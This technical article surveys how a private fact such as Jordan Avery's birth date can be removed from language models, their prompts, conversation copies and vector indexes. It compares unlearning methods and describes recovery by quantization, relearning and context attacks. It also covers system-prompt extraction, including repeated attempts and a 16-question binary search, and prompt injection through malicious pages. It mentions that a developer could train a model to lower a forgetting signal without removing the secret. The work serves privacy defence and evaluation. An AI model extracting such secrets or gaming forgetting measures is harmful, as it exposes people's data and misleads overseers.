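Operators often quantize a model after testing it, which means rounding its weights to fewer digits so that it needs less memory. With four bits, each weight can take only 16 values within its group. Unlearning tends to change each weight very little, and rounding can undo a small change. *QUAIL* (2026) gives the rule that updates smaller than half the gap between neighboring values disappear. This is slightly too strong, since a weight that starts near a rounding boundary can cross it with a smaller change. If weights are spread evenly between the boundaries, an update of a tenth of the gap will change the rounded value of about one weight in ten, and the rest will round to the same values as they would have without unlearning.

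Quantizing an unlearned model can restore much of the knowledge it was meant to forget. In *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026), unlearned models kept on average about 13% of the original model's knowledge of the forgotten MUSE news articles before four-bit quantization and about 54% after it. *QUAIL* reports recovery above 80% in some settings. In *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026), Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues attribute the problem to unlearning updates spread thinly over all the weights. They concentrate the updates in an adapter so that rounding doesn't erase them.

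Quantization does not undo every method, though. *KUDA* (2026), which changes the model's internal representations, reports no consistent recovery at eight or four bits. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports mixed effects. At four bits, the score for knowledge of the forgotten text rose by 9.4 points to 28.8 on the MUSE news articles and fell by 5.4 points to 25.5 on the books. In both papers, the developers were testing their own method. Hu and colleagues, who had no method to promote, report that quantization recovered little of the private information in their tests. Their data are closer to Avery's date of birth than news articles are, so quantization is probably less of a concern for an operator removing personal details than the MUSE figures suggest. The operator can easily check by running the tests on the quantized model that will go into use.

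Further fine-tuning is harder to guard against. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) trained unlearned models on the TOFU forget set again and found that those unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO or training to say "I do not know" rapidly regained the forgotten information. The paper's own method slowed this down, but a retrained model resisted even better. *BLADE* (2026) reports a similar weakness in its own method. On TOFU's smallest forget set, a language model acting as judge gave the method 0.97 out of 1, the best score of the eight methods compared, but one epoch of training on the forget set weakened both it and a rival method, PDU.

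In these experiments, training on the forget set would teach the secrets to any model, including one that had never seen them. Only the speed of relearning, compared with the retrain reference, can show that something was left over. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) excludes the secrets being tested from the new training data. A retrained model should then have no way of producing them, yet unlearned models tended to recover them, which is better evidence that the information was still in the weights. This result also matters more in practice, because a customer who fine-tunes an unlearned model for a harmless purpose could unintentionally bring a secret back.

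*Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) examines released models from eight unlearning methods to test whether signals inside an unlearned model can forecast this kind of recovery. A reliable forecast would spare operators from trying every possible fine-tuning run. The paper's title hints at a risk that a developer could train a model to lower the signal without removing the secret.

### Five methods in K-Bench

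Yu and colleagues compared five ways of editing the weights under the same training budget. Each method tried to make a model forget 1,000 of the 5,000 invented people merged into its weights. The methods were gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO with and without a KL term, and training to say "I do not know". They also trained a retrain reference on only the other 4,000 people. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B. Free recall is how much of the true value the model reproduces when asked directly. A run fails if the agent does not finish in the required format with a usable answer. The agent's leak rate counts part of a secret, such as the city in an address, as a partial leak.

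| Treatment | Free recall | Forced choice | General usefulness | Agent's leak rate | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 46% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 100% |
| Gradient difference | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 94% |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 31% |
| NPO with KL term | 0.74 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.59 | 45% |
| "I do not know" training | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 98% |
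| Retrain reference | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 63% |

NPO reduced free recall from 0.78 to 0.52, but in forced choice the model still picked the true value 95% of the time, compared with 11% for the retrain reference. The edit had made the model less likely to state the secrets but had hardly affected its ability to recognise them. The reference scored below the 25% expected from guessing, possibly because the false options resembled values it had learned for other people. The standard for forgetting on this test is the reference's 11%, so a method that reached 25% would still fall short.

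Gradient ascent brought the agent's leak rate to zero because the agent no longer worked. Every run failed, and general usefulness also fell to zero. The model still picked the true value 59% of the time. "I do not know" training produced the most misleading result. Its agent leaked at a rate of 0.07, the same as the retrain reference, so a tester who looked only at leak rate would call it a perfect match. But its forced-choice score was 0.95, and 98% of its runs had failed.

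Yu and colleagues conclude that recognition of the secret survives wherever the model remains usable. Their results for Llama and Qwen3.5-9B support this, but Mistral-7B is a partial exception. On Mistral-7B, NPO reduced free recall to 0.04 and forced choice to 0.40 and left general usefulness at 0.85. The forced-choice score is still well above the reference's 0.14, and the agent failed on 55% of runs, compared with none before treatment. NPO also scored 0.21 on MUSE's test for signs of past training, where 0.5 is chance and the reference scored 0.54. A score that far below 0.5 is as sure a sign of past training as a high score.

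The base model mattered as much for the agent's stability. "I do not know" training broke 98% of runs on Llama, 45% on Mistral and 9% on Qwen, so an operator who tested it only on Qwen would think it safe for agents.

### Twenty published methods on three models

Yu and colleagues then ran twenty published methods on the same three models, with 200 questions about forgotten people and 200 about retained people for each combination of method and model. They ranked the methods by K-Score, which multiplies forgetting, preservation of the retained answers and the agent's stability. If at least half of the runs failed on either set of questions, they recorded a terminal collapse and gave no score.

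| | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-Score without unlearning | 0.210 | 0.486 | 0.231 |
| Highest-scoring method | FLAT, 0.763 | RMU, 0.726 | LoKU, 0.743 |
| Terminal collapses out of 20 | 16 | 11 | 5 |
| Methods that passed the eligibility gate | 1 | 6 | 10 |
| Retrain reference, from the five-method study | 0.669 | 0.871 | 0.927 |

The best method differs for each model. FLAT, which trains the model towards refusals, scores highest on Llama but collapses on the other two models, while RMU scores highest on Mistral but collapses on Llama. In a smaller experiment with six methods and three random seeds, the choice of method explained 64% of the variation in K-Score, and the pairing of method and model explained another 24%. Methods divided broadly into those that break the agent and those that don't, and this division was fairly stable across models, but the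 order of the top methods was not. On Mistral, RMU scored 0.726 and another method, WGA, scored 0.722 in a single run, which is too close to rank them.

FLAT had the highest K-Score on Llama, above even the retrain reference. The agent never stated a complete secret in any channel, including when Yu and colleagues paraphrased the question or asked the model to complete a sentence. The untreated model leaked on 70% of the completion prompts. FLAT's model filled in plausible but false values, as a model that had never seen the secret would also do. Yu and colleagues therefore credit FLAT with resisting extraction but do not claim that it removed the secret. FLAT also kept only 73% of the correct answers about people the model was supposed to remember. The reference lost points for its failed runs, so FLAT's lead mostly shows that a high K-Score does not measure how close a model is to retraining.

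The eligibility gate prevents a method from offsetting one kind of damage with a good score elsewhere. To pass, a method must keep at least 80% of the untreated model's correct answers about retained people, add no more than 20 percentage points of failed runs, and avoid terminal collapse. Yu and colleagues then rank the passing methods by how well they suppress leakage. One method passed on Llama, six on Mistral and ten on Qwen. Only ELM, which tries to erase a concept with a small change to the weights, passed on all three.

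A method can pass the gate without forgetting anything. The suppression figures appear to be one minus the agent's leak rate, and on that reading the untreated Mistral model would score 0.486. Five of the six methods that passed on Mistral scored between 0.269 and 0.434, so their agents leaked more than an untreated one. They also gave 29% to 46% more correct answers about retained people, so the extra training seems to have improved recall of everyone, including the people to be forgotten. Only RMU, at 0.751, clearly suppressed leakage. On Qwen, LLMU passed with a score of 0.223, slightly below the untreated model's 0.231. The gate would be more informative if it also required a minimum improvement over the untreated model.

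### How far these results carry

The most serious objection to the leaderboard is that much of the collapse may have nothing to do with forgetting. The unlearning methods train on plain questions and answers, but the agent must write thoughts and tool calls in a fixed format. In a control experiment, Yu and colleagues trained an adapter on plain questions and answers about only retained people, then ran the agent with it on the other three substrates. The agent halted with a format error on 92.8% of questions. Unlearning with examples in the agent's own format might avoid many of the collapses, but Yu and colleagues leave this to future work. The objection does not affect the forced-choice results, because that test does not use the agent.

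The leaderboard also may not test the methods as published. Yu and colleagues list ten implementations that differ from the released code, including nine of the twenty methods on the leaderboard. ELM ran without one of its three loss terms. REVS, which pushes secret tokens down the model's ranking of possible outputs, pushed them only about a third as far as its released code does. LAW, an editing method, skipped the step that calibrates the size of its edit. All twenty methods were trained for the same number of epochs, and most did not have their settings tuned individually. A poor score is therefore weak evidence that a method performs badly on its own benchmark. The differences probably matter less for the general finding, because the methods with faithful implementations also failed to demonstrate removal.

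The untreated Llama agent already failed on 50.5% of forget questions in the leaderboard runs, just over the threshold for terminal collapse. Yu and colleagues exempt the untreated model from that label but apply it to any method that leaves the failure rate unchanged. Two of the sixteen methods labeled as collapsed on Llama got the label mainly because of this high baseline, since they added only 2.5 and 7.5 points of failures. The other fourteen added at least 20 points each, so most of the labels reflect real damage. The baseline is still a problem for the Llama scores, and the retrain reference failed on 63% of Llama runs. The Mistral results are more reliable because neither the untreated model nor the reference failed at all.

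The secrets in K-Bench came from an adapter, not from pretraining. Secrets from pretraining might be harder to remove if many documents repeat them, or easier if only one or two mention them. LACUNA comes somewhat closer to testing such secrets, because Boglioni and colleagues mixed invented articles, forum posts and reviews into continued pretraining. The secrets also resurfaced in its tests. Shankar and colleagues found no method in the families they reviewed that matches a model retrained without the forget set. These studies used different set-ups and all suggest that unlearning doesn't fully remove secrets, but none tested removing a fact that a large commercial model learned in its original pretraining.

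### Filtering and retraining

Retraining without the forget set avoids having to find and undo the right corrections, because the new training run never makes them. Boglioni and colleagues call filtering the data and retraining the most straightforward solution, but reject it as infeasible because of the cost. Filtering doesn't change a model that has already been trained, so it works only if the developer filters before the first training run or pays for another one.

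The work needed to remove a secret from the weights depends heavily on how it got there. Of the treated models in K-Bench, only the retrain reference met the standard for forgetting on every model tested. It scored between 0.11 and 0.14 in forced choice and was as useful as the original. Building it required training on 4,000 short profiles, which is little more work than unlearning the other 1,000. A company that fine-tunes a model on its customers' data is in much the same position. If it keeps the original weights and the training records, it can delete Avery's records, train a new adapter and discard the old one, so it has little reason to risk an approximate method.

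For a secret from pretraining, the same procedure would mean repeating the most expensive step in building the model. But developers train new models from time to time, so a reasonable plan is to add Avery to the filter for the next pretraining run, suppress the date in the current model until then, and tell Avery what they have done. Suppression leaves the date in the current model, so this plan may not satisfy a legal duty to erase it without undue delay.

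Retraining removes only what the filter catches, so the filter has to catch every document that contains the secret, including any that misspell Avery's name or give the date in another format. An incomplete forget set limits retraining just as it limits gradient ascent. The developer must also check where the new training data came from. Text generated by the old model, or by another model trained on the same documents, may contain Avery's date, and training on it could put the date into the new weights. The developer must also delete the old checkpoints, because each one is a complete copy of the model that learned the secret.

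## Secrets in the system prompt and conversation

Deleting Jordan Avery's date of birth from a system prompt takes one edit, and the deletion is exact. A model's output depends on its weights and its input, so if the date is in neither, the model behaves as though nobody had ever supplied it. The operator can get the equivalent of a retrain reference by running the same model without the sentence. But while the date remains in the prompt, the model can still read it, even if it has been removed from the weights. Yu and colleagues report that their agents revealed secrets held in prompts or retrieval stores on 22–86% of queries. Finding every copy is harder than making the edit, because programs resend, summarise and cache conversation text.

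### How a model copies a value from its input

An attention layer contains several heads, each of which moves information between positions in its own way. At position *i*, a head computes a query vector *q*<sub>i</sub> and compares it with a key vector *k*<sub>j</sub> at position *i* and every earlier one. The comparison gives each position *j* a weight

*a*<sub>ij</sub> = exp(*q*<sub>i</sub> · *k*<sub>j</sub> / √*d*) / Σ<sub>m</sub> exp(*q*<sub>i</sub> · *k*<sub>m</sub> / √*d*)

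where *d* is the length of the vectors. The head then adds a transformed version of Σ<sub>j</sub> *a*<sub>ij</sub> *v*<sub>j</sub> to position *i*, where *v*<sub>j</sub> is a value vector computed from the contents of position *j*. If one key matches far better than the others, the head in effect copies from a single place.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes how two attention heads in different layers combine to continue a pattern. Suppose the system prompt contains "Avery was born on 14 July 1983" and the model has just written "Avery was born on". The first head has already copied information about each token to the position after it, so the position of "14" contains information about "on". The second head, called an induction head, uses this information to attend to "14" and make it more probable as the next token. Once the model has written "14", the same steps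 produce "July". The process needs two layers because, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains, the positions of "14" and the latest "on" share no information until the first head has acted. A real prompt contains "on" many times, so a useful head has to match more than one preceding word.

The first evidence that these heads matter came from models with one to three layers. According to *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), the models became better at using earlier text at the point in training when induction heads appeared, and removing the heads made them worse at it. In larger models, copying from a long input seems to depend on a small share of the heads, less than 5% according to *DySCO* (2026).

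A model can copy the meaning of text without copying its exact words. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found a second kind of induction head that copies whole words by meaning and works in parallel with the kind that copies tokens. When they disabled the token-copying heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have repeated exactly. A defence that stops a model from reproducing "14 July 1983" could therefore still let it write "mid-July 1983" or give the date in French.

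### When the prompt and the weights disagree

Researchers study the competition between copying and recall by giving a model a statement that contradicts a fact it can recall. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin et al., 2024) used 10,000 prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The prompts covered only facts that GPT-2 completed correctly without the false statement. When the false statement was included, GPT-2 ranked the false answer above the true one 96% of the time. The attention layers contributed more to this result than the feed-forward layers. The attention heads that favoured the true answer did so mainly by making the copied word less probable, and did little to make the true one more probable.

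An operator might therefore be able to suppress a secret by adjusting a few heads. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) reversed and scaled down one head in a model with 1.4 billion parameters, which raised the share of answers taken from the prompt to 88% and cut recalled answers to 4%. Preventing a secret in the prompt from leaking would require the opposite change, which they found harder to make. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, found that the heads favouring stored facts suppress copying in general, and that strengthening them could suppress even a true statement in the prompt. An operator who tried to protect Avery's date this way would probably also stop the agent from repeating order numbers and addresses that it needs to copy. The heads' effects also varied by subject, more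 so in the larger of the two models tested.

Models do not always copy the answer in their context when it conflicts with their memory. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated the experiment of Yu, Merullo and Pavlick on 31 models and found that larger models rely more on memory, though the pattern differed between model families. Changing only the wording of the question could shift the share of recalled answers by as much as 95 percentage points. Recent commercial models usually follow a single document over their memory. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put a false sentence before each of 450 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. When they had first answered from memory, Claude and GPT-5.5 still followed it about 85% and 84% of the time. Models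 were less likely to follow it on well-known subjects. After first answering from memory, Llama 4 Maverick accepted the false sentence for 84.6% of the least-known subjects and 53.8% of the best-known.

These experiments explain why erasing a fact from the weights does not hide it in the prompt. A model recalls a fact using what training stored about a name, but it copies directly from the text, so it can copy values it never saw in training. If erasure affects copying at all, it should usually help, because it removes the stored answer that competes with the one in the prompt. Fouilhé and colleagues found something similar in small models, which rarely gave a book's true author when the prompt named a false one. Tests without the false statement showed that these models had never learned who wrote the books, so they had no stored answer to compete with the prompt. Avery is an obscure private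 person, so even before unlearning the model would have little stored knowledge that could interfere with copying from the prompt.

### The argument of "UnUnlearning"

*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) uses this ability to argue against unlearning as a way of controlling what a model can do. It calls putting removed knowledge back through the prompt "ununlearning", and it supports its argument with an example rather than experiments. Suppose a model knows that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big striped cat, and that a zebra is big and striped and gallops. A developer then removes the concept of a tiger perfectly. The model must keep "big", "striped" and "cat" to reason about other animals, so a user can define a tiger in one sentence and the model can reason about tigers again.

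Better unlearning would not help, because even a model that never encountered tigers in training could understand the definition. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers who want to prevent a particular use of a model must also filter its inputs and outputs. They accept that filters have limits, since the same request may be harmful in one context and harmless in another. Refusals can also reveal information. If a model refuses to explain one chemical recipe but explains similar ones, the refusal suggests which recipe is dangerous.

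The argument is strong for hazardous knowledge, where the harmful conclusion follows from harmless facts that a useful model must retain. It is weaker for personal data, which Shumailov and colleagues expressly leave out. Nothing else in the model implies that Avery was born on 14 July, so only a user who already knows the date can restore it by typing it into the chat, and that user learns nothing when the model repeats it.

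That reply holds only if the same person supplies and reads the fact. In an agent, a developer may write the date into the system prompt, or the program may add it from an earlier session, and a stranger may then ask for it. The privacy case is therefore harder to set aside for agents than for a chat model with an empty prompt.

Text in a prompt can also help a model recover knowledge that its weights still contain. In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) used related passages and example questions alongside other attacks, and found that unlearning methods with similar scores under direct questioning could differ greatly under these attacks. Such recovery means that unlearning failed, whereas ununlearning works even when the knowledge is completely gone from the model.

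### Models that never learned the material

Retraining without the hazardous material offers the cleanest test of Shumailov and colleagues' claim. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch after filtering out documents related to biological threats. Their stronger filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models did much worse on questions about biological threats, with no apparent loss of unrelated ability. They also resisted learning the subject during 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of related text.

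O'Brien and colleagues then wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, the filtered models performed well, even though they had never learned the material. The questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, so the test shows that the models could find an answer in a passage, not that they could plan an experiment with it. But an attacker who wants Avery's date of birth only needs the model to find it.

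One defence, circuit breaking, did resist the test. It trains small adapters that push a model's activations on hazardous text away from their normal directions, and the treated models had difficulty answering even when given the abstract. But when O'Brien and colleagues combined fine-tuning with the abstract, every defence they tried failed. An attacker who can download the weights can do both. A company that serves a model through an API can prevent users from fine-tuning it, so circuit breaking may be more useful there.

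O'Brien and colleagues also point out that a model which has to be given dangerous information can be useful to a company that controls access to it. The company could connect the model to a specialist database only for trusted users. They say that if a person can search for the information directly, a model that searches for it probably adds little.

### Unlearned models that can still use supplied facts

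Some unlearning methods damage a model's ability to use a fact given in its prompt, as well as its ability to recall the fact from its weights. This can prevent the model from helping someone who supplies the fact legitimately, even if it looks like extra protection. Suppose Avery has their date of birth removed from the weights and later asks the agent to complete a passport form, giving the date in the request. The agent should be able to use it.

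In *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can still use forgotten information when it appears in the prompt. They applied six unlearning methods to two models, then asked about the forgotten authors, who were invented for the TOFU benchmark, with the correct answer in the prompt. Most of the methods seriously damaged the models' ability to use that answer. After RMU, which scrambles activations on the forgotten text, Gemma-2B often produced strings of repeated fragments instead of an answer. UNDIAL, which trains the model towards new answers without directly penalising the old ones, damaged this ability less but also made the models forget less.

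Their remedy adds a third term to the objective, beside those for forgetting and retaining. For each forgotten question *q* and a passage *c* containing the answer, it penalises the difference between the unlearned model and the original:

E<sub>F</sub> [KL(*p*<sub>θ</sub>(· | *q*, *c*) ‖ *p*<sub>0</sub>(· | *q*, *c*))]

The term applies only when the passage is present, so the model can learn to use the answer from the prompt without recalling it from the weights. The scores in the table come from a language model judge, and 1 is the best score. An ideal unlearned model would score low without the passage and high with it.

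| Model and method | Without passage, standard | Without passage, added term | With passage, standard | With passage, added term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, NPO | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Gemma-2B, RMU | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Gemma-2B, UNDIAL | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-8B, NPO | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-8B, RMU | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-8B, UNDIAL | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

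The term almost completely restored the models' ability to read from the context. With NPO it also raised recall by about six points on both models, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the two goals can conflict. In one example, the RMU model trained with the term also handled a paraphrased passage and one that required simple reasoning. It did worse with long or contradictory passages, but still better than the standard version.

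An operator's choice depends on who controls the prompt. If only Avery can put the date in the prompt, the repaired model is clearly better. But if a developer's instructions or another user's document may contain the date, the repaired model will read it there just as well, so the operator must keep it out of the prompt by other means.

### Telling a model to keep a secret

Developers sometimes put a secret in the system prompt with an instruction not to reveal it. The instruction is just more text in the same input, so the secret is still there and attention heads can still read it. The instruction works only if training has made the model more likely to obey it than to disclose the secret, whatever the user asks next. Yu and colleagues cite system prompt extraction as an established way that language models leak information.

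Instructions can change how much a model uses its prompt. When Jeripity Venkata told five models to use their own knowledge, with the false sentence still in the prompt, the share of answers that followed the sentence fell from nearly 100% to between 6% and 71%, depending on the model. These figures do not estimate how often secrecy instructions fail, because nobody was trying to extract anything and ignoring a false sentence is a different task from protecting a true one. They show that an instruction about which source to use can work well on one model and poorly on another. Fouilhé and colleagues also measured large effects of wording, which is another reason not to trust an instruction tested on a few questions.

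Even a small failure rate is a problem when the attacker can try again. If an instruction holds on 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one leak in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, but an attacker can learn from each failure, which makes a leak more likely.

A user may be able to work out Avery's birth date without the agent stating it. If the agent will say whether Avery was born before a given date, the user can halve the range with each question. A century contains about 36,500 days, so 16 truthful answers are enough to find the exact date. A filter that looks for the date in the agent's replies would detect nothing until the user had finished. Even if an instruction keeps the date out of the final answer, it may still appear in the agent's reasoning text or in the arguments of a tool call.

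A secrecy instruction is easy to add and may prevent casual disclosure. It is reasonable protection for wording that a company would prefer not to publish, but an operator should not rely on it to protect a password or another person's data in a prompt.

### Deleting a secret from the prompt and its copies

An operator who finds Avery's date in a prompt should first remove it from the template that feeds every conversation, to stop new copies from forming, and then clean up the old ones.

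The *prompt template* is the simplest to edit. The operator deletes the date, deploys the new version and ends or reloads sessions that started with the old one. Version-control systems keep earlier versions, so the date will remain in the project's history unless someone rewrites that history. If the secret is a password, the operator should simply revoke it.

*Few-shot examples* show the model what a good response looks like, and developers may build them from real conversations. An invented person can replace Avery without changing the format the example teaches. The developer should also check any program that chooses examples automatically, because the example with Avery's date may appear only for certain requests.

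In the *stored conversation*, the date may be in several places even if Avery typed it only once. The agent may have repeated it in a reply, passed it to a tool and received it back in a result. A chat program usually resends earlier turns with each new message, so any remaining copy goes back to the model. Replacing each copy with a neutral placeholder is often safer than deleting whole messages, since some programs require every tool call to have a result. Hiding a message on the user's screen does not necessarily delete it from storage or from the text sent to the model.

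*Compacted summaries* need separate treatment because a search for the date may miss them. For example, a summary that describes Avery as "43 last July" contains most of the secret without stating the date. If the original messages still exist, the operator should remove the secret from them and then generate a new summary. If the program has discarded them, someone has to edit or delete the summary. Long-term memory stores, which agents search across sessions, may hold further summaries.

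A *cached prefix* holds the key and value vectors that the model computed for the start of a prompt. To remove the date, the program has to discard the cache from the date onwards and compute it again, because in every layer after the first, the vectors at later positions also depend on what attention copied from the date. Changing the prompt normally does this for new requests, because the cached text no longer matches, but the old vectors may stay in the provider's memory until they expire.

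Operators have the least control over copies in *provider logs*. The provider may keep requests to investigate abuse or errors, and the operator can only rely on the contract, change the available settings or ask for deletion. Operators should also check their own logs, because a monitoring tool that records complete prompts keeps a second copy of every conversation, often with a different retention period.

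| Copy | Who can delete it | How long it lasts without action |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt template | The operator | Indefinitely, including old versions |
| Few-shot examples | The operator | Indefinitely, including copies in test files |
| Stored conversation | Whoever stores it, sometimes at the user's request | Until a retention limit, if there is one |
| Compacted summary | Whoever stores the conversation | Possibly longer than the original messages |
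| Cached prefix | The provider, or an operator that runs its own model | Usually minutes or hours, depending on the service |
| Provider logs | The provider | The period in its terms, or longer if the law requires |
| The operator's own logs | The operator | Whatever period the operator has set |

An operator can check the live prompt by recording the model's full input in a test session and searching it for the date, including other formats and descriptions of it. Asking the agent whether it knows the date is unreliable, because a refusal looks much the same whether or not the prompt contains the date.

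### When the agent needs the secret to do its job

Deletion is not an option if the task requires the value. An agent that books flights must give the airline a passenger's date of birth and a key for the airline's system, but the model itself often doesn't need either value.

The best arrangement in such cases is to put a label in the prompt, such as "passenger date of birth", in place of the secret. The model writes the label in its tool call, and the program replaces it with the real date just before sending the request. If the airline's reply repeats the date, the program must change it back to the label before adding the reply to the context. The model never receives the date, so no prompt can extract it. This works particularly well for passwords and API keys, which a model has no reason to read.

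The program must also restrict where it will fill in a label. Otherwise a user could persuade the agent to put the label in an email, and the program would replace it with the date. A rule might allow the date only in the airline's passenger form and the key only in requests to the airline. Lin and colleagues list related defences for agents, including controls on which capabilities a program grants and where information may flow. Because these rules are in ordinary code outside the model, they do not depend on the model following an instruction.

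A reference is less useful when the model has to reason about the value. If the agent must decide whether Avery qualifies for a fare for people over 60, a tool can check Avery's birth date and return yes or no. The tool should accept only that fixed question, because a tool that compares the birth date with any date it is given would allow the 16-question search. Some tasks need the full text, such as interpreting a medical history written in a doctor's own words.

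For those tasks, the program can supply the text only at the step that needs it and remove it afterwards. This shortens the exposure if the program also removes any reasoning, tool results or summaries that repeat the text. It can do this by running the step in a separate conversation and returning only the conclusion to the main one. During the step, the model can still reveal anything it was given.

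Limiting data by user reduces the harm from such a leak. Before building the prompt, the program must check who has logged in and load only the records that person may see. A successful extraction by Avery then yields only Avery's own date. If the prompt instead lists 50 people, like the block of 50 biographies in Yu and colleagues' context tests, an instruction to discuss only the current user leaves the other 49 exposed. Restrictions on tools are still necessary because a malicious web page or document could cause the agent to send the logged-in user's data elsewhere.

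An operator can combine the three arrangements by limiting data by user in every session, passing references wherever the model only has to move a value, and supplying the text itself only for steps that require reading it. None of them erases the secret, because the program still needs a stored copy to fill in the label or load the record. If Avery asks for erasure and the operator has to comply, the operator must delete the stored copy too, and the agent will then have to ask Avery for the date again to make the booking.

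## Secrets in searchable text and agent memory

Before an operator can delete a secret from searchable documents, someone has to find it. A passage that gives Jordan Avery's date of birth has no field naming Avery as its subject. By the time Avery asks for erasure, software may also have copied the date into overlapping passages, embeddings and summaries. An agent's long-term memory often has the same problem, because it stores past conversations as text that the agent searches later.

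### From a document to the prompt

Suppose a company makes Avery's staff profile searchable. An indexing program first cuts the profile into chunks, because whole documents would soon fill the model's input. In the index that Yu and colleagues built for K-Bench, each chunk is 1,200 characters long and repeats the last 100 characters of the previous one. The overlap keeps any phrase of up to 100 characters whole in at least one chunk, but it also duplicates some text. A new chunk starts every 1,100 characters, so a 12-character date such as "14 July 1983" has about an 8% chance of appearing in full in two chunks.

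An embedding model then computes each chunk's embedding, a vector that usually has several hundred numbers. The program stores the vector in an index, together with the chunk's text or a pointer to it.

Comparing a query with every vector is slow in a large collection, so most indexes check only some of them. K-Bench's index sorts its vectors into 1,024 groups and searches the groups closest to the query. Another common design, the hierarchical navigable small world (HNSW) graph, links each vector to several of its near neighbours. A search starts at one vector and keeps moving to neighbours that are closer to the query.

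When the agent searches for "Jordan Avery date of birth", the program computes a vector *q* for the query and compares it with a chunk's vector *p*, often by cosine similarity:

cos(*q*, *p*) = (*q* · *p*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*p*‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The program pastes the text of the highest-scoring chunks (five in K-Bench) into the model's input as a tool result.

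The tool result contains the date word for word because no step between the index and the prompt rewrites the text. A refusal or a filter on the answer comes too late to change the tool result. Yu and colleagues report that retrieved secrets tend to appear in tool results. A search can also expose the date when nobody asked for it. If a user asks where Avery works, the chunk that names the employer may also contain Avery's date of birth.

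### Finding every passage about a secret

One search rarely finds every passage. Suppose the index contains three passages that bear on Avery's date of birth.

| Passage | Relevant text | Contains "Jordan Avery" | Contains "14 July 1983" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, from the staff profile | "Jordan Avery, a civil engineer, was born on 14 July 1983. The engineer leads the bridge team" | Yes | Yes |
| B, the next chunk of the profile | "born on 14 July 1983. The engineer leads the bridge team" | No | Yes |
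| C, from the newsletter of 14 July 2023 | "J. Avery, who leads the bridge team, turns forty today" | No | No |

An operator who searches for Avery's full name finds passage A and deletes it, but the agent can still work out the date from passages B and C. Passage B states the date for the leader of the bridge team, and passage C identifies that leader as Avery. Passage C also implies the date by itself if the chunk includes the newsletter's date. Searching for the date instead would have found A and B but missed C.

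If the program saved a document identifier with each chunk, the operator can delete every chunk of the profile at once, which removes A and B. To find C, the operator needs a list of the other ways people refer to Avery, such as initials, a former name, misspellings, an email address or a job title. The operator should also search for other date formats and for mentions of Avery's age or birthday.

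Similarity search can help find paraphrases such as C, which is close in meaning to a question about Avery's birthday. However, the agent's own search tool is poorly suited to this job. It returns only the five nearest passages, so the operator has to repeat the search after each round of deletions to see the next ones. It also returns passages whether or not they concern Avery, so it is not obvious when to stop. An approximate index may also skip a relevant passage. For a single erasure request, comparing the query with every vector is worthwhile, even if it takes minutes.

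Someone then has to read the results. "J. Avery" might be Jamie Avery, and many people were born on 14 July 1983. Deleting every match would also remove information about other people.

The work is easier if a program tags each chunk with the people it mentions when adding it to the index, because the operator can then look up Avery's tag. Kelly, writing for Waxell, a company that sells controls for agents, points out that an embedding can be traced to a person only if somebody built and maintained a map between the two. The tags will still miss any mention the program failed to recognise. The operator should also delete the source documents before the chunks, or the next scheduled indexing run will put the passages back.

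### How vector indexes delete

Once the operator has found the passages, the database may not erase their vectors when told to. In *How Should We Evaluate Data Deletion in Graph-Based ANN Indexes?*, Yamashita, Amagata and Matsui (2025) define three ways to delete from an HNSW graph. Let *P* be the vectors, *N* the links between them, and *F* the set of entries flagged as deleted. *Logical deletion*, usually called soft deletion, adds Avery's entry to *F* and answers each query with

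*R* = SEARCH(*q*, *P*, *N*) \ *F*

The search covers the whole graph, and the program then drops flagged entries from the results. Avery's vector is still in *P*, and searches on other subjects can still pass through it. *Physical deletion*, or hard deletion, removes the vector and all links to it. *Rebuilding* makes a new graph from the remaining vectors.

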